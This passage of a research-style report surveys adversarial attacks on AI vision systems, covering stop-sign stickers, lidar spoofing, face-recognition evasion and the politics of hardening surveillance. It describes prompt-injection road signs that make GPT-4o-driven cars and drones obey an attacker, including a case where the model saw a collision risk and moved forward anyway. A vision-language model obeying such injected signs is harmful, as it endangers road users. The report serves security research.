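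Crude methods are also much better at blocking information than at producing the false answer an attacker wants. Covering a camera prevents it from identifying anyone, but cannot make it identify an innocent person as a wanted one. Jamming a drone's sensors alerts its operators to an attack, whereas tricking its software into labeling a launcher as a truck does not.

Gilmer and colleagues find one surveillance case convincing for a similar reason. They imagine people banned from a site trying to get past its face recognition cameras while guards watch for odd behaviour. A mask would draw attention, so the intruders need a disguise that fools the software and looks ordinary to the guards. The disguise can involve more than tiny changes, but the intruders have no simpler option comparable to knocking over a stop sign.

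### Do AI agents make attacks cheaper?

The sceptical case depends on attacks taking a lot of effort, and that can change. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents, language models that can write and run programs by themselves, could break published defences for image classifiers. An agent succeeded if its altered pictures cut the defended model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

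The best agent broke 11 of 51 defences in their original research code, or 21%. Another broke 18 of 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises, but did much worse on the original code, where the paper gives its success rate as both 13% and 17%. No agent broke any of the 16 defences that used an old version of one programming library. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

These agents used models from early 2025 or before. Carlini and colleagues note that agents had gone from solving 4% of the problems in a standard software-repair test to solving 55% in under a year, so 21% is probably a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026. But the agents in the benchmark had the defence's code and could set every pixel. Someone attacking a car or a police camera usually has neither advantage, and also has to put a physical object in the right place.

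Apruzzese and colleagues could still be right even if AI agents make attacks on models easier, because attackers compare methods. If agents make ordinary hacking and phishing easier by the same amount, criminals have no new reason to fool the model. Agents matter most where crude methods cannot achieve the goal, such as producing a false match to a chosen person, because the skill required may be the main obstacle there.

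### What would change a sceptic's mind

One well-documented case could do much to weaken the view that the danger is overstated. It would have to show that an outsider deliberately fooled the AI in a car, camera network or weapon system, that this changed what the whole system did, and that a simpler method would not have worked as well. A test in which agents cheaply built attacks that worked on unfamiliar commercial systems in the street, rather than on a computer, would also undermine the argument that such attacks are too expensive.

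Figures on how often people attempt attacks would be even more useful, because p in Raff and colleagues' formula is currently mostly guesswork. Brazil's labour courts could help supply such a figure by publishing how many filings Galileu checks and how many it finds with hidden instructions.

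## The view that some of these systems should not be defended

Researchers disagree about how common attacks are, but most agree that stopping them would be good. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that whether it is good depends on what the system does and to whom. Their main example is face recognition. Employers, landlords and police forces install it, and the people in front of the cameras rarely have a say. Even opting out can be intrusive. Clearview AI, which collects pictures of faces from the web, required people who wanted to opt out to send it a picture of their government ID.

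In 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme on defences, saying that machine learning must be "incapable of being deceived". Albert and colleagues ask who would be deceiving it. A camera cannot distinguish a protester's mask from a bank robber's, and security engineers call both wearers attackers. The group argues that hardening a system takes options away from the people subject to it, and that engineers should consider those people first. They do not conclude that nobody should secure AI, and one of them, Siva Kumar, later co-wrote a book on how poorly organisations protect it.

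### What people lose when attacks stop working

The most obvious loss from defending these systems is people's ability to refuse surveillance. A photographer at a demonstration can alter her pictures before posting them so that software cannot detect the faces, but a better-defended model would detect them anyway.

Attacks can also reveal how a system works. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Someone could use it to find out whether a company had trained on her photograph, and perhaps sue. Other attacks reconstruct a secret model from its answers, which may be one of the few ways to discover whether a lender's software considers race. These uses are a weaker reason to leave a model vulnerable, because an auditor with legal access could answer the same questions without attacking the model.

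Albert and colleagues also fear an arms race. They imagine a state that uses face recognition to suppress a peaceful protest. The protesters cover their faces, so the state adopts software that recognises partly hidden ones. When the protesters switch to patterned clothing, the state installs a defence against it. They then try specially printed glasses, and the state switches to identifying people by their irises or the way they walk.

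The scenario is invented, and it doesn't quite support their conclusion. The state turns to more invasive methods because the glasses work, so leaving the system weak could have the same result. Car surveillance is a real case of tracking that no longer depends on one identifier. Schneier, a co-author of the 2020 paper, drew attention in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (2026) to cameras that can track a car without its number plate. But police would want that ability even if nobody had ever tampered with a plate.

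### The comparison with spyware

Albert and colleagues take their proposals from the campaign against commercial spyware, which authoritarian governments have bought and used against activists and dissidents. They want companies that sell AI to check customers' human rights records, turn away those with the worst ones and refuse to harden systems against people such as protesters. They also propose that products log how customers use them and what attacks they encounter, and suggest that products might switch themselves off when misused. They think engineers should ask where the products they secure will end up.

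The proposal on logging could backfire, since a record of attacks on a face recognition system would include people who tried to avoid it. Refusing a customer may also achieve little if the defence is already public, as in the group's own scenario, where the state uses a toolkit released by the Chinese company Baidu. The group admits that voluntary measures have had limited success in preventing spyware abuse.

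Comiter, who wants protection against attacks to be compulsory, accepts much of this argument. In his Belfer Center report, he compares a kidnapper who wears patterned glasses to evade police cameras with a Uighur Muslim in China who wears them to avoid state surveillance. He suggests that human rights groups teach people about such attacks, as they might teach them about encryption.

This leaves Comiter with a difficult question about publishing defences. Officials who discover a flaw in ordinary software have to decide whether to reveal it so that the software's owners can fix it. With AI, the flaw is already public but has no fix, so officials would have to decide whether to reveal a fix once they found one. A published defence could help police in both Ohio and Xinjiang, and Comiter does not say whether helping the former justifies helping the latter.

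### How long a cloak lasts

The best-known tool for shielding faces is a program that Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, designed for people who post photographs online. It is a poisoning attack carried out by the person in the picture. A face recognition model turns each face into a list of numbers and treats faces with similar lists as the same person. Let Φ(x) be the list for the user's photograph x, and Φ(t) the list for a photograph t of somebody else. Fawkes looks for a change d that makes

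the distance between Φ(x + d) and Φ(t) as small as possible, with ‖d‖ < ρ,

where ρ is a limit meant to keep the change invisible. A company that copies the altered photographs then learns the wrong face for that name. When a street camera later takes an ordinary picture of the user, the model should take her for someone else.

Shan and colleagues reported at least 95% protection, and 100% in tests on services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. They warned that the protection would weaken if a company obtained many unaltered pictures of a user, such as those posted by friends or employers. By April 2021, people had downloaded the program 500,000 times.

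*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) showed that the company gains an advantage over time, because the user can't change the alteration to a photograph once the company has copied it, but the company can retrain its model whenever it likes. The researchers tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on pictures of celebrities. An older model misidentified protected people 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected people. After the researchers trained it on pictures the tools had altered, it misidentified protected people no more often than anyone else.

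A company could also defeat these tools by waiting for better models. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, worked well only against the model it had been designed to fool. The April 2021 update failed against MagFace, a model published the month before. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a version of OpenAI's CLIP, which came out in the same month as LowKey. Updating Fawkes did not protect earlier users either. The new version alone could fool one model every time, but when half of a person's pictures carried the old alteration and half the new one, that model was wrong only 6% of the time.

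Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that the curated pictures may have made the company's task easier than it would be in practice. But they assumed that users had altered every picture, and found that one unaltered picture could greatly reduce the protection. They worry that people will post photographs they would otherwise have kept private, and they call for legislation instead.

Newer tools address some of these weaknesses. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) describes alterations meant to survive software that cleans images, and tests them on four recognition models. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) extends the testing to ten models. Neither could test models that did not exist yet, but the alterations to a photograph posted today will eventually have to work against those models.

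Disguises worn in front of a camera have an advantage here, because the wearer can choose a new one after the operator has installed a defence. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) tested painted face patterns on 20 people with this kind of protection in mind. The advantage disappears if the police keep the footage, because a later model might recognise a face that the disguise hid on the day. According to TechRadar's *The end of anonymous protest*, forces in Britain, France and the Netherlands already use face recognition on recordings after an event.

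### Laws against hiding from cameras

An ordinary mask is simpler than any of these tools, and police can counter it without improving the model. The Scottish Police Federation warned that there would be "little point" in spending millions on live face recognition without a power to remove face coverings, according to Scottish Legal News' *Police call for powers to remove face coverings*. A law that lets police remove masks can therefore defend a recognition system much as retraining the model does.

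England and Wales have had such a law since 29 June 2026, when parts of the Crime and Policing Act took effect, as Byline Times (2026) reported. It is now an offence to wear or use an item that conceals someone's identity in an area the police have designated around a protest. The maximum penalty is a month in prison, a £1,000 fine or both. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new offences, police may designate an area only if they reasonably believe that three conditions hold:

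- a protest is taking place there or may do so;
- it has involved crimes or is likely to;
- the designation would help to prevent or control them.

A designation can last up to 48 hours. Police could already order people to remove masks in certain areas, but someone could obey, walk elsewhere and put the mask back on. The factsheet gives this loophole as the reason for the offence and does not mention face recognition.

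Critics connect police face recognition with the restrictions on masks at protests. Big Brother Watch (2026), a British privacy group, objected when police planned to use live face recognition at protests on 16 May, six weeks before the mask offence took effect. The Act exempts coverings worn for health, religion or work, but not those worn by someone who fears losing a job or being identified by a foreign government. Lord Strasburger proposed amending the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* to add a general defence of reasonable excuse, but the final Act kept the narrower list. Police have since used the power at several protests. They banned masks at both an anti-immigration rally and the counter-demonstration, according to AFP's *Masks banned at planned UK protests*.

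It is unclear whether the offence covers patterned glasses or face paint, because an officer could still recognise the wearer. A court might have to decide whether hiding from a machine counts as concealing one's identity.

Florida's law on number plates is clearer about machines. The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (2025), in force since 1 October 2025, makes it a crime for a driver to knowingly apply material that interferes with "the ability to record any feature or detail" on a plate. This was previously a traffic infraction. The act also makes it a crime to buy or possess a "license plate obscuring device", with heavier penalties for selling one or using one to commit a crime.

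Benn Jordan, a YouTuber who opposes mass vehicle tracking, designed a pattern that leaves a plate readable to people but makes automatic readers misread or miss it, according to The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S*. Carscoops argues that the wording of Florida's law is broad enough to cover his pattern, whether or not legislators had it in mind. A state memo in December 2025 interpreted the law less strictly for some ordinary plate frames, as WFSU (2025) reported. The memo is unlikely to help Jordan, since the act lists the plate number itself among the features that nobody may obscure.

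The case for the Florida rule is stronger than the case for a general ban on masks. States issue number plates so that other people can identify a car, for example after a hit-and-run, and faces have no such purpose. In *Masking protest*, Britain's former biometrics commissioner, Fraser Sampson, notes that people in Britain have no general duty to show their faces in public, but also no express right to hide them. He adds that police face recognition will achieve little without a power to make people uncover their faces.

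### The same mask on a stalker

A technique that hides a protester from a camera will also hide a fugitive, or a stalker waiting outside someone's home. Leaving a system weak helps all of them, and the most skilled and determined will benefit most. It may also put innocent people at risk, because a flaw that lets one person avoid a match might let another create a false one. On this reasoning, the law should decide what police may do with a system, and engineers should then make it work reliably within those limits.

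A weak model also does little to stop abuse by the people who operate it. Techdirt reports that in 2024 a police officer in Orange City, Florida, looked up his ex-girlfriend's number plate at least 69 times in a plate-reader database. She could have hidden from the searches only if she had known about them, and covering her plate today would be a crime. Rules on who may search and regular checks of the search records would address the abuse directly. The rules also have to cover new uses as they appear. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) describes searches of the same company's network for people rather than cars, some of which mentioned race or signs of political affiliation.

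A rough calculation shows why limits should come before hardening. Suppose hardening produces n extra correct identifications. Let u be the share that officials abuse, G the benefit of a proper identification and H the harm of an abusive one. The net gain is

n × [(1 − u)G − uH].

If an abusive identification does ten times as much harm as a proper one does good, hardening is worthwhile when u is 5%, because the bracket is then 0.45G. When u is 20%, the bracket is −1.2G, and every improvement in the model does more harm than good. These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores false matches and the cost of hardening. But the formula does show that limits on abuse make a system more worth defending, because they lower u.

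### Where nobody limits the system

This reply to Albert and colleagues assumes that someone can impose limits. A Uighur in Xinjiang has no independent court to appeal to. In Hungary, the authorities used biometric scanning to monitor the 2025 Budapest Pride march, according to TechRadar, and the marchers could hardly have turned to the same government for protection. Where u is close to 1, hardening does harm, and engineers have good reason to refuse the work. Their refusal may not protect anyone for long, though, because the state can hire other engineers or ban masks.

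Britain is somewhere in between. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use of live face recognition unlawful, so the courts can impose limits. But in May 2026 Big Brother Watch complained that Parliament had never explicitly authorised the technology. Rhodes (2026), in *Sarah Jones sets new Uk Government Facial Recognition Safeguards for 2026*, reported in November that the government planned rules for live face recognition in public places and a watchdog to oversee it. If so, Britain made it a crime to hide from the cameras at some protests before it had written specific rules for their use.

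Albert and colleagues' argument is therefore more convincing as a condition on defence than as an objection to it. A public body should decide whether a system ought to exist, and for what purposes, before it spends money making the system harder to resist. That decision is easy for a car that recognises stop signs, since almost everyone on the road wants it to work, but police face recognition at protests needs a much fuller justification.

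Comiter's test of whether to use AI for a task is based on how vulnerable the system is, how much damage an attack would do and whether a method without AI could replace it. A face recognition network that nobody could fool might pass that test even if it was meant to track a religious minority.

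## Can an attacker make a real vehicle drive dangerously?

It is unclear how often a fooled camera would lead to dangerous driving, because most published experiments test only whether the camera system can be fooled. A few have used production cars, but the largest of these recorded which signs the car displayed rather than how it drove.

### From cropped photographs to whole scenes

Eykholt and colleagues tested the stop-sign stickers outdoors by fixing a phone to a car and filming as they drove towards the sign from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph. They tested every tenth frame. When they replaced the careful hand-cropping with looser, partly random cropping, the model still misclassified the sign about 90% of the time, but as the intended speed limit only about 70% of the time.

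Nobody crops the pictures for a real car, so its software has to find the sign itself. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu and colleagues ran two ordinary detectors on the same videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as normal ones. The group suggested several reasons. A detector draws a box around each object, but rarely in exactly the right place, so the stickers appear in a slightly different position each time. It can also use the sign's surroundings, and it works with more detail. Eykholt's team had shrunk every sign to 32 by 32 pixels, so changing a few pixels had a large effect, whereas each prediction by YOLO, one of the two detectors, used at least 64 by 64.

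Lu's group did not claim that detectors were immune, and two months later it published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues redesigned their own attack to make the detector miss the sign altogether, even as the sign's position, size and angle changed. Outdoors, YOLO missed the sign in 63.5% of video frames when it carried stickers and in 72.5% when a printed poster covered it. The poster also hid the sign from Faster R-CNN, a detector it had not been designed for, in 40.2% of outdoor frames.

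The attack worked from up to 30 feet (about nine metres) away. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 13 metres to stop even if it brakes hard, so it has to detect the sign from farther away than that to obey it. A detector that recognised the sign at 20 metres and lost it at nine would already have detected it early enough for the car to stop. Eykholt and colleagues left tests on moving vehicles for later work.

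Patterns strong enough to fool a detector are easier to see. *ShapeShifter* (2018), another successful attack on Faster R-CNN, describes its altered signs as overt. A person would probably notice the pattern, but would still recognise the stop sign.

### Tests on cars that people can buy

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a maker of car electronics, claimed the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial sign-recognition system. They concentrated on speed-limit signs because most commercial systems of the time recognised no others. They knew nothing about the software in the car, so they designed signs to fool their own model and relied on the same signs fooling the car's system too.

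To avoid printing hundreds of signs, the researchers showed about 1,500 designs on a television screen, photographed them from different positions and tested the pictures on a second model. About 100 designs fooled it in more than 90% of the views where it had read the normal sign correctly. From these they chose a smaller set by hand, printed them at full size and drove past them on a test track in Israel at 30 to 70 km/h.

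About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap. These designs had survived two rounds of selection, so one chosen at random would presumably have done much worse. But an attacker could select designs the same way, especially one who owned the same kind of car. Morgulis and colleagues also counted it as a success when the recognition system froze for about a minute, which they had not expected and could not explain. They read their results from the car's internal data network, which showed what sign the system had recognised but not whether the car would have changed speed.

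Lane markings affect the steering more directly. A car that keeps itself in lane follows the painted lines continuously, so a false line can pull it sideways at once. Accounts differ on what Tencent's researchers achieved with a Tesla in 2019. Lohn's primer says they made the car swerve, but Morgulis and colleagues say they had created a false lane with stickers and not yet shown the effect in real driving. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of the field, describes experiments in which Tesla's Autopilot followed a fake lane into oncoming traffic. That is a dangerous manoeuvre rather than a wrong label, though an attentive driver could have taken the wheel.

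In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee reported that a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign made the camera in a 2016 Tesla read the limit as 85, and the car began to speed up under cruise control. The camera was an older model made by Mobileye, which objected that a person might misread the sign too. That may be true, but a person would know that 85 mph is an unlikely limit for such a road.

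The tests above all used one make of car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four production models from 2023 and 2024, all from bestselling US brands. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from the cars. They used three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and built two versions of each, one on YOLO and one on Faster R-CNN. One car recognised both signs and the other three recognised only one each, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign and attack version to test.

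Of these, 28 failed. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models the attacks were not designed for. Wang's team had to rebuild the attacks because the original code was not public, but poor rebuilding probably doesn't explain the gap, since their versions did about as well as the originals, or better, under the original conditions.

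Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. One was the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, which had transferred to other models only 18.9% of the time in its original paper. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular car. That car's owner might reasonably care more about these two attacks than about the 28 that never worked.

Wang and colleagues tested the cars only on the roof of a car park in bright sun, at 5 mph, with three runs for each combination. Three failures do not rule out an attack that works occasionally, because one with a 30% chance of success would fail three times in a row about a third of the time. The low speed may also have made the sign easier to detect. The cars started about 50 metres from it, so they had 22 seconds to detect it. At 30 mph they would have had less than four.

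### How cars remember a sign

While looking for reasons why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept signs in memory after the signs were gone. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot where it had been. The three cars still behaved as if the sign were there, and dropped a stop sign from the display only after passing its position. Ordinary object tracking keeps an object in memory for about three seconds at most.

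Memory makes a sign harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose a car has n chances to detect a sign as it approaches. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember it. If h is the probability of hiding the sign at each moment and the moments are independent, the attack succeeds overall with probability

hⁿ.

To fake a sign, the attack needs to succeed only once. If a is the probability of producing a false detection at each moment, the overall probability is

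1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

If a car checks for signs at ten moments, an attack that hides a sign 90% of the time at each one will hide it at all ten only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. An attack that produces a false sign half the time at each moment will produce at least one 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9% of the time.

A pattern that fools the camera in one frame will often fool it in the next, so real moments are not independent. If the attack either always worked or always failed during an approach, memory would make no difference and the two figures would be 90% and 50%. Real cases probably lie between full independence and this extreme.

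Wang and colleagues applied a similar formula to measurements of the three attacks at different distances. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the attack by Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign in an average of 56.8% of frames over the last 30 metres. It hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between five and ten metres, so a car that remembers signs it has detected would nearly always notice the sign before passing it. The estimated success rate of the attack as a whole fell to 6.6%.

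This estimate overstates the car's safety. It counts an attack as failed if the sign appears on the display at any point before the car passes it, even at six metres, which is much too late to stop at 30 mph. An attack that hid the sign until the last ten metres would count as a failure but could still send the car through the junction.

Nor does memory explain the results of the road tests very well, as the figures for each car show.

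| Car | Sign | Attacks that worked | Remembered the sign for a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The only car without a memory resisted every attack, and an attack fooled just one car, which had a memory. Wang and colleagues describe memory as one possible factor, but these cars must have had other protection too, perhaps just a camera model different from the ones the researchers had used to build the attacks.

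False signs are more worrying. Wang and colleagues estimate that one published method would succeed against unfamiliar models 12.4% of the time when used to hide a sign and 64.2% when used to fake one. They tried only hiding attacks on the four cars, so the estimate for fake signs has not been tested on them. A false stop sign on a fast road could make a car brake without warning in front of traffic. This could also happen by accident, for example if a pedestrian wears a shirt with a road sign printed on it, a case Gilmer and colleagues mention. Carmakers therefore have reason to check whether a sign makes sense where it appears, even if they never expect an attack.

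### Light, lasers and false distances

An attacker can also interfere directly with the camera or another sensor. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* describes attacks using projected light, which leaves nothing behind once the attacker switches it off. It also describes a translucent patch that researchers tested on the driver-assistance system of a Tesla Model X. The patch goes over the camera lens, so the attacker needs physical access to the car, and someone with that access has simpler ways to cause a crash.

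Lidar spoofing works from a distance. If a laser pulse takes time t to return, the lidar calculates

distance = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light. A false pulse that arrives 100 nanoseconds before the real echo makes an object seem 15 metres closer. Strong enough interference can also drown out the echo from a real object. The attacker has to keep hitting a small receiver on a moving car and match its timing, which is harder if the lidar varies the intervals between pulses.

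Some vehicles measure distance with two cameras, much as people do with two eyes. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. If B is the distance between the cameras, F their focal length in pixels and s the shift, then

distance = F × B / s.

With F = 1,000 pixels and B = 0.3 metres, a shift of 10 pixels means the object is 30 metres away. Repeating patterns such as stripes can confuse the software because each stripe looks like the next. If it matches a stripe to its neighbour and the measured shift grows to 15 pixels, the object appears to be only 20 metres away. A mismatch that reduces the shift would make the object seem farther away than it is, which is more dangerous. The error depends on the width of the stripes and their distance from the car, so a pattern that works at one point on the road may not work a few metres further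 on.

Combining two sensors can correct a false distance from one of them, but an attacker may be able to fool both. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work that used 3D-printed objects against systems that combine cameras with lidar.

### Signs that give orders

Burbano and colleagues studied a newer weakness in experimental cars and drones that use vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in words. Engineers hope the models' general knowledge will help vehicles handle rare situations, such as a road worker holding up a handwritten sign. But the vehicle may also follow a sign written by an attacker. This attack is a form of prompt injection in which the text reaches the model through a camera.

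Showing the car a sign with a written command often fails. In one example, the sign read "Proceed", but the model still output a command to stop for pedestrians. When the researchers changed only the sign's colours, the model output a command to go. So they automated the search for a sign that works. A separate language model generates short phrases, the researchers add each one to pictures of the scene, and the results guide the next round of phrases. A second program then searches for the best combination of phrase and colours.

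In mathematical terms, let I₁ to Iₙ be pictures of the scene, g(Iᵢ, s) the picture Iᵢ with the sign s added, and y the command that the attacker wants. The search looks for the sign s that makes

f(g(Iᵢ, s)) = y

true for as many of the n pictures as possible. There is no limit on how visible the change may be, because the sign has to be readable. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights but has to be able to query it, and is assumed to know the instructions that the vehicle's developer gave it.

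Burbano and colleagues tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL, which anyone can download. One of the tasks used DriveLM, a research system that asks a model a series of questions about street pictures and then chooses an action. The table shows how often each model issued the attacker's command, without a sign and with one. The first three rows use pictures that were not used in the search.

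| Task | Setting | GPT-4o, without and with sign | InternVL, without and with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (DriveLM) | Street photographs, sign added by computer | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Drone chooses a roof to land on | Simulated city | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Drone looks for a police car | Simulated streets | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | Printed sign | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
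| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | Printed sign | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

GPT-4o reads text better than InternVL, and in this experiment that ability, which is useful on the road, also made it easier to hijack. InternVL's results look less alarming partly because it drives worse even without an attack. It gave the dangerous command in a third of the street pictures with no sign present, so the attack added only 18 percentage points.

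Only the robot-car test used printed signs and a physical vehicle. The researchers placed a second robot in the first one's way, so the right command was to stop. GPT-4o correctly noted that moving forward could cause a collision, then told the car to go because the sign suggested it was safe. The researchers scored commands on photographs taken in different positions and lighting, so these figures count wrong commands rather than crashes.

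In the drone-landing task, the model had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one with the attacker's sign on it. Burbano and colleagues also ran a version in a flight simulator, where the drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof, but with a sign it went to the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. In the police-car task, the words "Police Santa Cruz" on an ordinary black sports car made the model identify it as the patrol car it was looking for. A fugitive could use the same trick to send a police drone after somebody else.

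The wording of a sign mattered more than its appearance, but attacks worked best when both were well chosen. In the landing task, a well-chosen phrase in plain colours worked on GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, and improving the colours raised this to 72.8%. A conventional adversarial pattern did much worse in the same task, changing the decision of a third model, LLaVA, 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture and 40% when it covered 64%. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but few attackers could cover two-thirds of a drone's view.

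Any passer-by can read an order in plain English and report it. In examples with DriveLM, signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, which would make the attack less obvious in some places. The attacker could also show the order on a display and take it away afterwards.

None of these results comes from a production car. The driving test used still pictures, and the researchers counted as "correct" whichever action DriveLM chose most often when no sign was present. All the datasets together contained just over 100 images. Both models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may respond differently to such signs. Burbano and colleagues justify using general-purpose models by noting that some commercial drone controllers can already run them.

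For a car, the risk depends on how much control its maker gives the model. A model that only suggests a route or explains a scene can do limited harm if separate software brakes for pedestrians. If the model controls the accelerator directly, a convincing sign may be enough to make the car drive dangerously. Filtering out all text would stop the attack but would also make the car ignore road workers and temporary signs. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the vehicle has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation, which is much harder than reading it.

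### What a backup can catch

Lidar and radar may detect crossing traffic, but they are little help in reading signs, for which the obvious backup is a map. Driverless taxis such as Waymo's have detailed maps and several kinds of sensor, so a hidden stop sign alone is unlikely to make one drive through a junction without stopping.

Ordinary cars seem to have less protection. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 leading US brands that offer sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no mention of any source except the camera. Some of these cars may still use a map that the documents don't mention. The four test cars, however, resisted most attacks, and they must have done so without a map, because no map would have shown the temporary signs used in the tests on the roof of a car park.

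A designer who adds a map must also decide what the car should do when the map and the camera disagree. If the car always follows the map, it will miss a temporary stop sign at roadworks. If it stops whenever either source shows a stop sign, an attacker can no longer hide a mapped sign from it, though memory already makes hiding signs harder. A false sign, which memory makes easier to use, still works. To reject a false sign, the car needs some evidence that the sign doesn't belong there, such as a map that shows no junction for the next mile.

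In most cars on the road today, the driver is the final backup. A driver can ignore a wrong speed limit on the dashboard, and can brake for a stop sign that the car missed. Drivers have much less chance to correct sudden braking or a sharp turn, and they may pay less attention as they come to trust the system. The staff who help driverless taxis remotely can free a car that has stopped for a false sign, but they are unlikely to intervene in the second or two before a collision. They may be more useful afterwards, if they notice that several cars have had trouble at the same place.

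### One flaw in many cars

Cars of the same model usually run the same software, so a sign that fools one should fool the others. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that it often won't fool a different model. The two attacks that always hid the stop sign from one car never worked on the other car that recognised stop signs.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, which is probably too high. They tested only one model from each of four brands but, to keep those models anonymous, counted the sales of every model from five brands. Other models from the same brand may have different cameras or software. Even Toyota, the largest of the five, accounted for only about 12% of new US vehicles that year across all its models.

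A flaw in a single car model could still make one junction dangerous quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5,000 cars a day pass an altered stop sign and 2% of them, or 100 cars, are the vulnerable model, while the rest drive normally. If each vulnerable car has the one-in-100 collision risk from the earlier example of tape on a quiet junction, and no driver intervenes, the chance of at least one crash on the first day is about 63%.

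To cause harm in many places, an attacker would have to put up many signs, and each one would be another chance for someone to notice. An attack over the internet, by contrast, can reach every connected car at once. The danger from signs would spread further if several carmakers used the same supplier's camera system or the same vision-language model. Burbano and colleagues did not test whether a sign designed for one such model works on another. They searched for signs separately for GPT-4o and InternVL, and their "transferability" figures refer to new pictures rather than new models.

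Shared software also makes defence easier. A company that learns of an attack can update every affected car, or tell its driverless taxis to avoid a junction until someone has inspected the sign. Even if it cannot fix the weakness in the camera model, it can add a map check or limit how hard the car brakes for a sign that nothing else confirms. But the company has to learn of the attack first. Wang and colleagues reported their results to the manufacturers, which an attacker would not do, and a car that misses a stop sign without hitting anything may leave no record that anyone examines.

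## Can people hide from AI surveillance or trigger false matches?

Researchers have repeatedly hidden people from surveillance software, and in several recent tests they succeeded more than half the time. Most of the researchers used a handful of volunteers and models they could study beforehand. Making the software mistake one person for another is harder, and a human reviewer is more likely to catch that error than to notice that the software missed someone.

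### How the software finds and identifies people

A person detector looks for bodies in video. It can raise an alarm when someone climbs a fence at night, or pick out the few minutes of a long recording that show a person. It scores many overlapping boxes in each picture for how likely they are to contain an object, and keeps the box with the highest score. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, explain why this makes detectors hard to fool. If a pattern lowers the score of the best box, the detector keeps the next best. To hide someone completely, the pattern has to lower the score of every box that overlaps with that person, and there may be thousands.

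A face recogniser compares the list of numbers for a passer-by's face with the lists for the faces on a watchlist. If a and b are two such lists, the usual measure is

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖).

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The system declares a match when the similarity reaches a threshold that the operator sets.

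Suppose the match threshold is 0.60, and a wanted man's face scores 0.75 against his police photograph. If patterned glasses lower the score to 0.55, the system reports nothing. Any drop of more than 0.15 would have hidden him, whereas a stranger who scores 0.10 against the same photograph would have to gain 0.50 to be mistaken for him. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why avoiding a match is usually easier than being mistaken for a particular person.

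Attacks on software that detects people do little against software that recognizes faces, and vice versa, because a patterned sweater leaves the face uncovered and patterned glasses don't hide the body.

### Clothing that hides a body

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) presented an early pattern for hiding people from an AI detector, a square about 40 cm wide to hold in front of the body. A program started with random colours and adjusted them repeatedly to lower the detector's scores. It also rotated, resized and dimmed the square at random so that the pattern would still work when seen through a real camera. One version came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as another kind of object instead of a person.

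When the researchers digitally added the best version of the square to photographs, the detector YOLOv2 found only 26% of the people it had found without it. With a square of random noise, it still found 87%. The researchers also filmed people holding a printed copy of their square and reported that it worked quite well, but gave no figures.

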